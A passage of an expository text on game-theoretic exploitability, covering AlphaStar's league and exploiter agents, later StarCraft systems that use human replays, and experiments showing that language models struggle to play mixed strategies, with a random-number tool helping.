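The agents played under anonymous accounts, and neither side was told whom it was facing. Vinyals and colleagues write that these conditions are suited to estimating AlphaStar's strength against a steady stream of opponents, but "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They stopped testing an earlier version because its anonymity had been compromised after 50 games, and they spread the final version's games over several accounts to make it harder to identify. Opponents who cannot tell that they are facing the same player again have no record of its play to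 study, so anonymity gave some of the protection that changing agents had given in 2018.

A single AlphaStar network can still randomise, because it uses its memory of the game so far to assign a probability to each possible action. This makes it a behaviour strategy, so by Kuhn's theorem a large enough network with perfect recall could reproduce any mixture of the agents in the league. But training rewarded each agent for winning against a mixture of opponents, and a best response to a fixed mixture never needs to be random. Any variety the final agents kept came from changing opponents and from a penalty for straying too far from human play.

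### Training against exploiters

The 2019 league looked for weaknesses during training instead. It contained three kinds of agents:

- *Main agents*, one for each race, were the ones that would eventually play on Battle.net. They trained against themselves and against frozen copies of everyone in the league.
- *Main exploiters* trained only against the main agents, to find their flaws. They did not have to be good against anyone else.
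- *League exploiters* trained against the whole league, to find strategies that nobody in it could beat.

After beating their targets or running out of time, main exploiters always restarted training from a network that imitated human play, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. In 44 days, the 12 agents produced almost 900 frozen players.

In half of its games, a main agent faced a frozen opponent drawn from the league with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time, and an opponent that it always beats never comes up. Under ordinary fictitious self-play, which picks evenly among past versions, an agent could keep losing every game against a rare strategy because those losses would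 hardly affect its average result.

In a smaller experiment, with one map and Protoss only, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the exploiters added. They rated the main agents' strength by Elo, where a higher number means a stronger player. They compared whole leagues by *relative population performance*, which is the share of games one league wins against another when each may draw only from its own agents and both use their equilibrium mixtures for that restricted game.

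| Agents in the league | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both columns improve with every addition. The right-hand column, the paper's measure of exploitability, evaluates the league's equilibrium mixture, which may include exploiters, whereas humans on Battle.net faced a single main agent. The rise from 6% to 62% is therefore good evidence that exploiters make a league as a whole harder to exploit, but weaker evidence that they make one agent safe to play repeatedly. The Elo ratings do measure the main agents, but an average over many opponents can hide a disastrous result against one.

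The same problem appears in a comparison of training methods. Agents that trained only against their latest selves forgot how to beat strategies they no longer met. Against whichever past version gave them the most trouble, they won only 46% of games on average, while agents that also trained against older opponents won 71%. The two groups' ratings were close, at 1,519 and 1,540.

Some evidence suggests that one main agent was nearly as good as a mixture of them. In the Protoss games, Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three agents beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat the exploiters and older main agents, so an equilibrium would put little weight on the older main agents.

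A human who kept meeting the same main agent could look for its flaws, as a main exploiter did in training. The main agent could adapt during training when an exploiter found a flaw, but its network was frozen on Battle.net, so a player who found one could have exploited it again in the next game, as long as they knew they were facing the same agent.

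## Strategies taken from many human players

Every agent in AlphaStar's league began as an imitation of human play. Recorded games by many people are a ready-made pool of strategies to mix. They are useful because people play differently from one another, while agents that learn only by playing against themselves tend to settle on a few strategies.

### Differences between equally good players

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture the strategies of a game such as chess or StarCraft as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many styles beat one another in cycles at that level. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends. Two players of equal overall strength can have a lopsided record against each other because one's style counters the other's. Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in every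 real game they tested, using about a thousand computer players per game. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also reports it in human play, using more than a billion match records.

The number of possible strategies is too large to search blindly. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies that behave differently, and Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the one before. In this cycle, each player uses the early moves to encode an identifying number, reads the opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. Nobody plays like this, and an agent would learn little from opponents who did. Records of human games cover only a tiny part of the space, but they show strategies used by players who were trying to win.

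Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how large a training pool has to be. They repeatedly replaced the oldest agent in a pool with one that beat the whole pool on average. Small pools kept cycling among strategies, but above a critical size nearly all pools reached the best strategy. Fewer styles exist near the highest skill level, so agents that start by imitating good players need a smaller pool.

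### How AlphaStar used replays

An agent that learns by trial and error tends to drop a new plan before it becomes good at it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly and loses more often, so it goes back to ground units. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft effectively.

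Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 anonymous replays by players in the top 22%. They trained a network to predict each action from everything the player had seen and done up to that point. They also summarised each player's strategy in a statistic called *z*, which lists the first 20 units and buildings in order and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The network received *z* as an extra input, but they left *z* blank 10% of the time, so the network learned both to follow a given human plan and to play without one. After further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players, this imitation network ranked above 84% of players on Battle.net.

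The league agents then improved on the network by playing one another. The main agents often received a z from a randomly chosen human game and could earn extra reward for following it. One reward depended on how closely the agent matched the opening order, and others on whether it built the same things over the game. Each reward was active a quarter of the time. Training also penalised agents when their action probabilities diverged from the imitation network's. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero only when they are identical.

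In the same small Protoss-only setting where they tested the exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data added:

| Human data used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| League training that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z and its rewards as well | 1,540 |

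Without human data, the agent did worse than the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent, which rated 418. Starting from imitation and then training without the penalty gained only 84 points over imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380, so keeping agents near human play throughout training helped much more than only starting them there. As in the exploiter experiment, these ratings are averages, so they show that human data made AlphaStar stronger but not whether it became harder to exploit.

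AlphaStar also played its Battle.net games without a z. The human plans had made its training more varied, but it did not draw one at the start of each of these matches.

### A pool of two players

Suppose someone wants to play rock-paper-scissors by copying other people, and only two players are available to copy. One is the familiar player who chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and the other chooses paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. Either player's strategy alone has an exploitability of 0.4.

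In each round, the copier makes a fresh draw and imitates the rock-lover with probability w and the paper-lover otherwise. The copier's moves then have these probabilities:

rock: 0.2 + 0.4w

paper: 0.6 − 0.4w

scissors: 0.2

An opponent who knows w can work out what each reply earns, by subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning:

rock: 0.2 − (0.6 − 0.4w) = 0.4w − 0.4

paper: (0.2 + 0.4w) − 0.2 = 0.4w

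scissors: (0.6 − 0.4w) − (0.2 + 0.4w) = 0.4 − 0.8w

Rock never earns the opponent more than zero. As the copier imitates the rock-lover more often, paper earns the opponent more and scissors earns less, so the copier is safest where the two earn the same. Setting 0.4w = 0.4 − 0.8w gives w = 1/3.

| Chance of copying the rock-lover | Rock, paper, scissors | Best reply | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
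| 0 | 20%, 60%, 20% | scissors | 0.40 |
| **1/3** | **33%, 47%, 20%** | **paper or scissors** | **0.13** |
| 1/2 | 40%, 40%, 20% | paper | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 52%, 28%, 20% | paper | 0.32 |
| 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | paper | 0.40 |

Mixing the two players removes two-thirds of the weakness. Changing how often each is copied can't remove the rest, because both players choose scissors 20% of the time and so does every mixture of them. Removing it requires another player who chooses scissors at least a third of the time. A third player with a mild preference for scissors, at 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors, would be enough. Copying that player in two-thirds of rounds and each of the others in a sixth produces an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

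A mixture is therefore safe only against the replies that its pool can cover. Copying people in proportion to their numbers does not give the right odds either, because those proportions reflect what people like to play and what their opponents have failed to exploit. If 80% of the players in a set of records are rock-lovers, a program that imitates the records as a whole will play rock 52% of the time and lose an average of 0.32 a round to anyone who answers with paper.

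Solving the restricted game, as DeepMind did for its first league, gives an even worse result here. The paper-lover beats the rock-lover by 0.16 points a round, so the equilibrium is to copy the paper-lover every time, which has an exploitability of 0.4. The calculation gives odds of 1/3 and 2/3 only if the opponent can use any move, including one that nobody in the pool favours. In StarCraft nobody can list all the possible replies, which is why AlphaStar's later league needed exploiters.

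### Widening the pool

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that training should widen the pool of agents instead of searching for a single best one. If a second pool can produce every mixture that the first can, it does at least as well against any opposing pool. Adding an agent that behaves like a mixture of existing members does not improve the pool.

A standard way to widen the pool is to add a best response to its current equilibrium. In the two-player example, the equilibrium is the paper-lover, and the best response is to play scissors every time. Adding this player creates a cycle in which scissors beats the paper-lover by 0.4, the paper-lover beats the rock-lover by 0.16, and the rock-lover beats scissors by 0.4. In the new equilibrium, a player copies the rock-lover and the paper-lover in 5/12 of rounds each and plays scissors in the remaining sixth. Each move is then played exactly a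 third of the time, so adding one player cuts the exploitability of the pool's equilibrium from 0.4 to zero.

The method then stops, because nothing beats the even mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues want to continue, since a pool can contain a safe mixture and still be poor at exploiting others. Their measure of this is *effective diversity*:

d = Σ pᵢpⱼ max(aᵢⱼ, 0),

where pᵢ is the equilibrium probability of agent i and aᵢⱼ is its average winnings against agent j. The three-player pool scores 0.08, whereas a pool of pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors scores 0.33. Both have a perfectly safe equilibrium, but pure paper wins 0.4 a round from the rock-lover and the paper-lover wins only 0.16.

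To raise effective diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or ties with, a method they call the *rectified Nash response*. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock trains against one that favours scissors and moves towards pure rock. If it trained against paper instead, it would become more like scissors, and the agents would grow more alike.

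Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a similar continuous game. With the same amount of training, the method produced pools of agents that beat those produced by training against the ordinary equilibrium or by simple self-play. But they warn that it can fill a pool with narrow specialists if each agent has a weakness that no other agent shares. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), which uses its own measure of variety, describes the opposite danger, in which training without enough variety gets stuck in a small cycle of strategies that opponents outside the cycle can easily exploit.

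### TStarBot-X and the return to replays

Starting from human play does not guarantee that a league will stay varied. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league for games between two Zerg players on one map. Their league generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts, the main agent kept getting stronger but settled within a few days on one of two early attacks.

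As a remedy, Han and colleagues returned to the replays and picked out six overlapping groups of human games, each featuring a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an attack with worker units. They trained a separate copy of the imitation network on each group and used these copies as starting points for new exploiters, so an exploiter that began as a Mutalisk player did not have to discover Mutalisks by itself. In a week-long comparison, these exploiters used a much wider range of units than those in the rebuilt AlphaStar league. The new league was only slightly stronger overall, but its main agents were clearly stronger.

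The final agent also learned from some hand-written rules, such as preparing for air attacks after seeing enemy aircraft. It won 35 of 36 games against four players in the Master and Grandmaster divisions. In each game, it had an even chance of playing without a z or with one drawn from a list of 25 taken from human replays. This is much closer to mixing human strategies than AlphaStar's Battle.net games were, since an opponent who had just lost to one plan could not count on meeting it again. One of the Grandmasters remarked on the agent's diverse strategies across matches. But the two Grandmasters played only seven and five games, and Han and colleagues did not test the same agent against people without the draw, so the results do not show how much the mixture contributed beyond the agent's general strength.

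Han and colleagues also counted the units that AlphaStar's own Zerg agent had built on Battle.net. Against other Zerg players it built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens. Some StarCraft followers had complained at the time that the agent kept launching early attacks that were easy to stop if expected. They thought this also hurt AlphaStar's play with the other two races, because those agents had never practised against a Zerg player who builds for the late game. A narrow range of plans is a weakness if opponents know a reply that the agent cannot handle, but not in itself, because an equilibrium can consist of very few strategies.

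### ROA-Star and repeated play

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point to released replays in which Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar's Protoss agent with a "cannon rush", a sneak attack using cannons built close to the enemy base. Vinyals and colleagues had tested AlphaStar against 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked human strategies, including a cannon rush, and the main agents' results against the set improved during training. Good results against these programs were evidently not enough to protect AlphaStar from people who used the same kind of plan.

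Huang and colleagues' own system, ROA-Star, played only Protoss and took its plans from 120,938 human replays. They grouped the replays by how similar the openings were, then sampled equally from each group to get 193 different z's. Rare openings were therefore as likely to be selected as popular ones. This keeps unusual plans in the set, although equal probabilities are not equilibrium probabilities either.

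AlphaStar's exploiters could choose their own strategies. Huang and colleagues rebuilt its league and found that these exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. Most of ROA-Star's exploiters instead had to follow one z until their next restart. Some started as copies of the main agent and refined a plan that it already won with often. Others started from the imitation network and practised plans that the main agent had not learned to carry out properly.

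ROA-Star also had an opponent model, which inferred the opponent's hidden buildings and units from what its scouts had seen. During training, agents earned a reward when scouting made these guesses more accurate. In a separate five-day test, adding the opponent model and scouting reward to the rebuilt AlphaStar raised its win rate against one plan from 22% to 52%, and against three others by 6 to 10 percentage points.

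Huang and colleagues then trained ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days on the same hardware and played each main agent against every agent from both leagues:

| Main agent | Average win rate | Win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar's average results look respectable, but one opponent beat it almost every time. An opponent who can study the agent first will look for a strategy that beats it that reliably.

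After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, in two sessions a week apart. Huang and colleagues used the same agent throughout, encouraged the professionals to look for its weaknesses, and let them watch replays between games. The agent played without a z, so it was not drawing from the human plans. It beat one professional 12-8 and drew 10-10 with the other two, who had both chosen to be paid more for a win than for a loss.

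Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star. The order of the results is less reassuring, because ROA-Star led all three players early on and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Two of the players recovered to finish level, so they must have won more than half of their later games. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the decline would have stopped at 50%.

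### Strategies from unnamed players

To mix strategies from many people, a designer first has to tell the strategies apart, but large collections of games often do not identify the players. Lei, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, separate the strategies without knowing who the players are. Their method, STRIL, trains a network to predict a player's actions from what the player has seen and done and from a short list of numbers attached to each record of play. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network so that they come to describe what is distinctive about that player's choices. In tests on two-player Pong, limit Texas hold'em and Connect Four, records of the same player generally ended up with similar numbers.

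STRIL then gives each record one of two scores. One is the *exploited level*, the average amount a strategy loses to the opponents in the data that beat or tie it. Only 5% of the records need to include results, because a second network estimates the score from records with similar numbers. If the rock-lover met every possible mixture equally often, its exploited level would be about 0.13, a third of its exploitability. But the score depends heavily on who the opponents were. In a collection with only the rock-lover and the paper-lover, the paper-lover doesn't lose on average, so it scores a perfect zero, although anyone who played scissors against it would win 0.4 a round.

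The other score, the *randomness indicator*, does not use results. It rates more random play as worse, which is misleading wherever good play requires mixing. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture would get the worst score. Lei and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method, but still use randomness as a rough sign of low skill.

STRIL discards the records with bad scores and imitates the rest. Lei and colleagues judged each resulting program by its average result against the player in the data it did worst against. When they filtered by exploited level, simple imitation in hold'em improved from an average loss of 1.255 chips to an average win of 0.662. In Pong, where −1 means losing every game, it improved from −0.832 to −0.343. The players in these tests were seven or eight saved versions of trained programs, not people, and no outside opponent looked for new weaknesses.

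For building a mixture, it would be better to keep the sorted strategies and calculate how often to use each than to discard weak records, though discarding them makes sense for someone who wants to copy the best player in a collection. A person who always plays scissors has an exploitability of 1, and if the data covered a wide enough range of opponents, a filter would remove that person's records before those of the rock-lover or the paper-lover. Yet the mixture of the three is safe because it copies that person in one round out of six.

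## Language models asked to play unpredictably

A language model also starts out by imitating people, because its developers train it to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of mostly human text. It writes a reply by drawing one token after another at random, according to the probabilities it predicts, so it might seem naturally suited to playing mixed strategies.

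To play a mixed strategy, a model has to choose the right probabilities and then produce moves that follow them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested these tasks separately and found that models have trouble with both. For example, if a model should show heads 2/5 of the time, it fails at the first task by choosing 1/2, and at the second by correctly calculating 2/5 but then always showing tails.

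### Why random sampling can give the same move every time

Random draws produce variety only if the probabilities are spread out. If a model gives "heads" a probability of 99%, it will choose heads 99 times in 100. A setting called *temperature*, T, can make the probabilities more even by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 2, the chance of heads falls from 99% to 91%. At T = 0, the model always takes the most likely token. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 coin flips at temperatures between 0 and 1. High temperatures also push all choices towards equal probability, which is wrong in any game where the equilibrium probabilities are unequal.

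Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds a great many random draws. But differently worded arguments can reach the same conclusion, and once the model has written that conclusion, its answer is almost certain. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of replies. All eight models switched abruptly from almost always "0" to almost always "1" as the stated probability passed 50%. Setting Gemini's temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference.

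Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found a similar gap between knowledge and play in a small model, Mistral v0.3. It could state the equilibrium of both children's games, but it did not play it in 1,000 separate trials of each prompt. The last column shows what an opponent who knew these frequencies could win per round:

| Game and instruction | Model's choices | Opponent's average gain |
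|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 77.9% heads | 0.56 |
| The same, told to play the equilibrium | 81.6% heads | 0.63 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 51.6% rock, 0% paper, 48.4% scissors | 0.48 |
| The same, told to play the equilibrium | 6.7% rock, 18.7% paper, 74.6% scissors | 0.56 |

In both games, telling the model to play the equilibrium made it easier to exploit. When Silva asked the model to write a program to choose its moves, the program correctly drew each move with equal probability. Silva then doubled the stakes when paper meets rock, which changes the equilibrium to a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors. The model's program still drew at random but with equal odds, so an opponent who always played paper would win a third of a point per round on average.

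### Opponents who know the probabilities

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested whether training a text predictor to be a helpful assistant makes it more predictable. They compared Llama 3.1 *base* models, trained only to predict text, with *aligned* versions trained further on instructions and human preferences. The opponent was a program that saw the model's probabilities for its next move, but not the move itself, and played the best reply.

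The models played 500 games of rock-paper-scissors, each with ten rounds, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the opponent could search one hiding place per round. These are the results for the larger models, with 70 billion parameters. Scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture, in theory | 0 | +71.4 |
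| Base model | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT, aligned using example answers only | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama-Instruct, Meta's own aligned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the base model lost about 0.15 points per round and Llama-Instruct lost 0.50. By comparison, a player who chooses rock 60% of the time can lose 0.4. Llama-Instruct was almost certain to play a particular move in some rounds, and all the aligned versions were more predictable after a win or draw than after a loss. A larger model was not necessarily harder to exploit, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct scored −36.9. In hide-and-seek, the base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds and Llama-Instruct in 31%.

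Models given a record of their earlier moves may play each option about equally often and still be predictable. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for 50 rounds of matching pennies, with a prompt stating that the equilibrium was 50/50. The smallest of their four models, with 8 billion parameters, drifted towards one face. The three larger models came close to equal frequencies, but did so by switching faces in most rounds.

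At temperature 0, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step, so the coins always matched and the matching player won all 50 rounds. The same happened with Qwen2.5-72B. The losing copy had the record of play and the goal of mismatching, and could have broken the pattern by repeating a face once. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured each match's distance from equilibrium using frequencies alone, and these matches scored zero, the best possible score. Temperature 0 is an extreme case because the model cannot randomise, but the larger models also alternated frequently at the usual setting of 0.7.

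### Foster's asymmetric matching pennies

To test whether models choose the right probabilities, Foster used a game in which a player's own prize is a distraction. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to mismatch. Row's prize comes first, in multiples of a base prize:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The number k is 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. These payoffs are equal when p = 1/2, so Row should play Top half the time at every prize level. Column's equilibrium probability of Left is 1/k, which makes Row indifferent between its two moves.

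When k = 2, every cell adds up to 3, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. For larger k it is not, and equilibrium play no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff. At k = 8, Row's equilibrium payoff is 1.875, but its equilibrium strategy, an even mixture, earns only 1.5 if Column always plays Right. Row can still lose by being predictable. If Row always plays Top, Column can play Right and earn 2 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 1.5, leaving Row with 1.

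Foster tested three models with published weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt described a single hypothetical game against "another participant", named the actions with letters, and did not mention randomising. When the models reasoned before answering, each chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8. In an earlier laboratory study, 96% of people did the same.

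In all 28 Gemma and Qwen replies that Foster sampled, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. This is the problem of indifference in a game played only once, but an opponent can still learn the model's tendencies from its games with other people.

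Gemini's replies were inconsistent between the two roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize and chose Right every time at k = 4 and k = 8. Two copies playing each other at k = 8 would therefore almost always play Top and Right, where Row gets the smallest prize.

### How listing order can imitate a mixture

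At k = 2, the same six models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts and Bottom first in the other half, so this pattern produced a nearly even split. As Row, each model chose Top in between 48.9% and 50.3% of replies, which looks like almost perfect equilibrium play.

An opponent who knew the order in the prompt could have predicted all of Gemma's choices. The pooled figure combines results from different prompts, much like pooling people who always show heads with people who always show tails. To find out whether a model is mixing, an experimenter has to repeat exactly the same prompt.

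Foster measured how often two replies to the same prompt agreed. At equilibrium, two copies playing Row would choose the same action half the time. At k = 8, the replies agreed 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who has played against one copy can therefore use that experience against another, as long as the prompts and settings are similar.

### Prescribed probabilities and a random-number tool

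Foster's other task had no opponent and no prizes. The prompt named one of two options and gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, with which the model should choose it. When the two probabilities were unequal, the models should have chosen the less likely option about one time in six on average. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini never chose it when they reasoned first. Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

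Showing the models their earlier choices replaced this habit with others. In sequences of ten decisions with equal odds, five of the models chose the named option close to half the time, but they switched options from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each option, so anyone who had seen nine choices could predict the tenth. When the named option had a probability of 1/3, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would give exactly three in about 12.

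A random-number tool largely solved this problem. The tool returned a number between 0 and 1, and the model decided whether to request one and how to use it. To choose an option a quarter of the time, for example, a model can pick it whenever the number is below 0.25. The tool reduced the average gap between the six models' choice frequencies and the stated probabilities from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3 points, about what perfect random draws would produce in samples of that size.

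The tool helped less in the game, where the models also had to choose the odds. Each cell in this table gives the figure without the tool, then the figure with it. The last column estimates how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all three prize levels. For each prompt, Foster used half of the model's replies to choose the opponent's best move and the other half to test it.

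| Model | Top as Row, k = 8 | Left as Column, k = 8 | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equilibrium* | *50%* | *12.5%* | *0%* |
| Haiku | 95.0% → 55.0% | 16.7% → 10.6% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| Luna | 97.5% → 58.3% | 23.1% → 15.6% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Qwen | 99.4% → 73.7% | 1.6% → 8.5% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini | 98.9% → 78.1% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Gemma | 99.7% → 99.0% | 14.7% → 9.0% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
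| Nemotron | 96.9% → 52.8% | 46.9% → 30.6% | 56.2% → 13.7% |

Gemma requested a random number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at the higher prize levels, where it went back to choosing Top. Gemini's use of the tool also fell, from every decision at k = 2 to 38% at k = 8. Nemotron kept using the tool but often drew with the wrong odds as Column. Choosing Left too often in that role lets Row collect the large prize more often. At k = 8, a Row player who always chose Top against Nemotron's odds would earn about 3.1 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.875. Column would also earn more than its equilibrium payoff, about 1.7 instead of 1.5, which is possible because the game is not zero-sum.

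With the tool, an opponent's estimated gains were about 4% to 14% against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, and statistically indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna. But Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen's. Foster collected only a quarter as many replies from Luna, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 9.3%, so Luna may be as exploitable as Qwen. The evidence that Haiku is hard to exploit is stronger, since it used the tool for nearly every decision and its choices were close to equilibrium in both roles.

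When the right odds are known, Foster recommends giving them to the model along with the tool. The model then only has to follow the odds, which all six models did well.

### Deciding whether to randomise

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had language models play a game in which each player had seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players picked an unused horse, and the faster horse won a point, with ties split. A player who picks at random from the remaining horses breaks even on average whatever the opponent does, because each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to meet any of the player's. Before each move, the system privately suggested a randomly chosen horse, so the model only had to decide whether to use it.

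Five models played ten tournaments against every other model and against themselves. The weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt explained that random play was the equilibrium. One of them regularly used its fastest horse early. When the stronger models faced one another, they followed the suggestions more often after that explanation, but they relied on their own plans against weak opponents. Relying on a plan can help against a predictable opponent, but it gives up the protection of random choice. Yang did not test the models against programs designed to exploit that weakness.

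### An opponent with a copy of the player

Anyone who can run the same model can study it before the game. If the model chooses Top in 99% of replies, one trial run will usually reveal its move. If its choices are more evenly mixed, many runs will reveal the probabilities. But when the model uses a random-number tool, a copy will receive different numbers, so an opponent can't use the copy's move to predict the draw in the real game. This works only if the numbers are unpredictable. Foster's tool generated them from stored seeds so that every draw could be replayed, and an opponent who obtained the seeds could replay them too.

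*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models such an opponent. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay a small fee to simulate it before she moves. *Mixed-strategy simulation* reveals the robot's probabilities, while *pure-strategy simulation* reveals the move it will draw from them.

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and Bob's robot plays each move with probability 1/3. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only those probabilities, which don't help Alice. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the move itself, so she wins every time. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one for each move, his overall odds are the same, but either kind of simulation reveals the move because he made the random choice before Alice examined the robot. Mixing evenly protects him only if the robot chooses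 its move after Alice inspects it, using a source of randomness she cannot copy. AlphaStar's random choice of agent had the same weakness once an opponent could identify the agent.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when one player, Alice, can pay to simulate the mixed strategy of the other, Bob. If Bob always sends a robot that plays the same equilibrium mixture, Alice already knows its probabilities and would gain nothing by paying for the simulation. In a zero-sum game, Bob's equilibrium mixture is therefore as safe as it was without simulation.

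Their other main results concern when simulation can make both players better off in games that are not zero-sum. In one example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. Each of them gains $20,000 if he cooperates, but he can also defect and keep her money. Without simulation he would defect, so she refuses to lend. Earlier work had shown that pure-strategy simulation can lead to an equilibrium in which both gain.

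Mixed-strategy simulation does not help here. Once Alice has paid the fee, she will lend to any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, the point at which her expected gain (0.833 × 20) matches her expected loss (0.167 × 100). Bob has no reason to send a more cooperative robot than that. Lending to that robot then earns Alice nothing on average, so she cannot recover the fee and does not simulate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the robot sees Alice's choice before it acts.

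The outcome improves if Alice can also choose a safer deal in which each gains $10,000 from cooperation and she loses only $25,000 if Bob defects. She now prefers the full loan only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Bob earns more from the full loan, so he has a reason to meet this higher threshold, which gives Alice an average gain of about $5,900 before the fee. If the fee is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit. In this equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that meets the threshold but occasionally sends one that always defects, and Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise takes the safer deal.

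Mixed-strategy simulation can also help both players in some games that combine trust with coordination, although deciding whether it helps in an arbitrary game is computationally hard. In some games it helps where pure-strategy simulation does not. Suppose Bob has to keep his profits in an account protected by a password. A randomly generated password keeps the money safe if Alice can learn only the probability of each password, but if she can predict the password itself, she can steal the money, so Bob will not cooperate with her.
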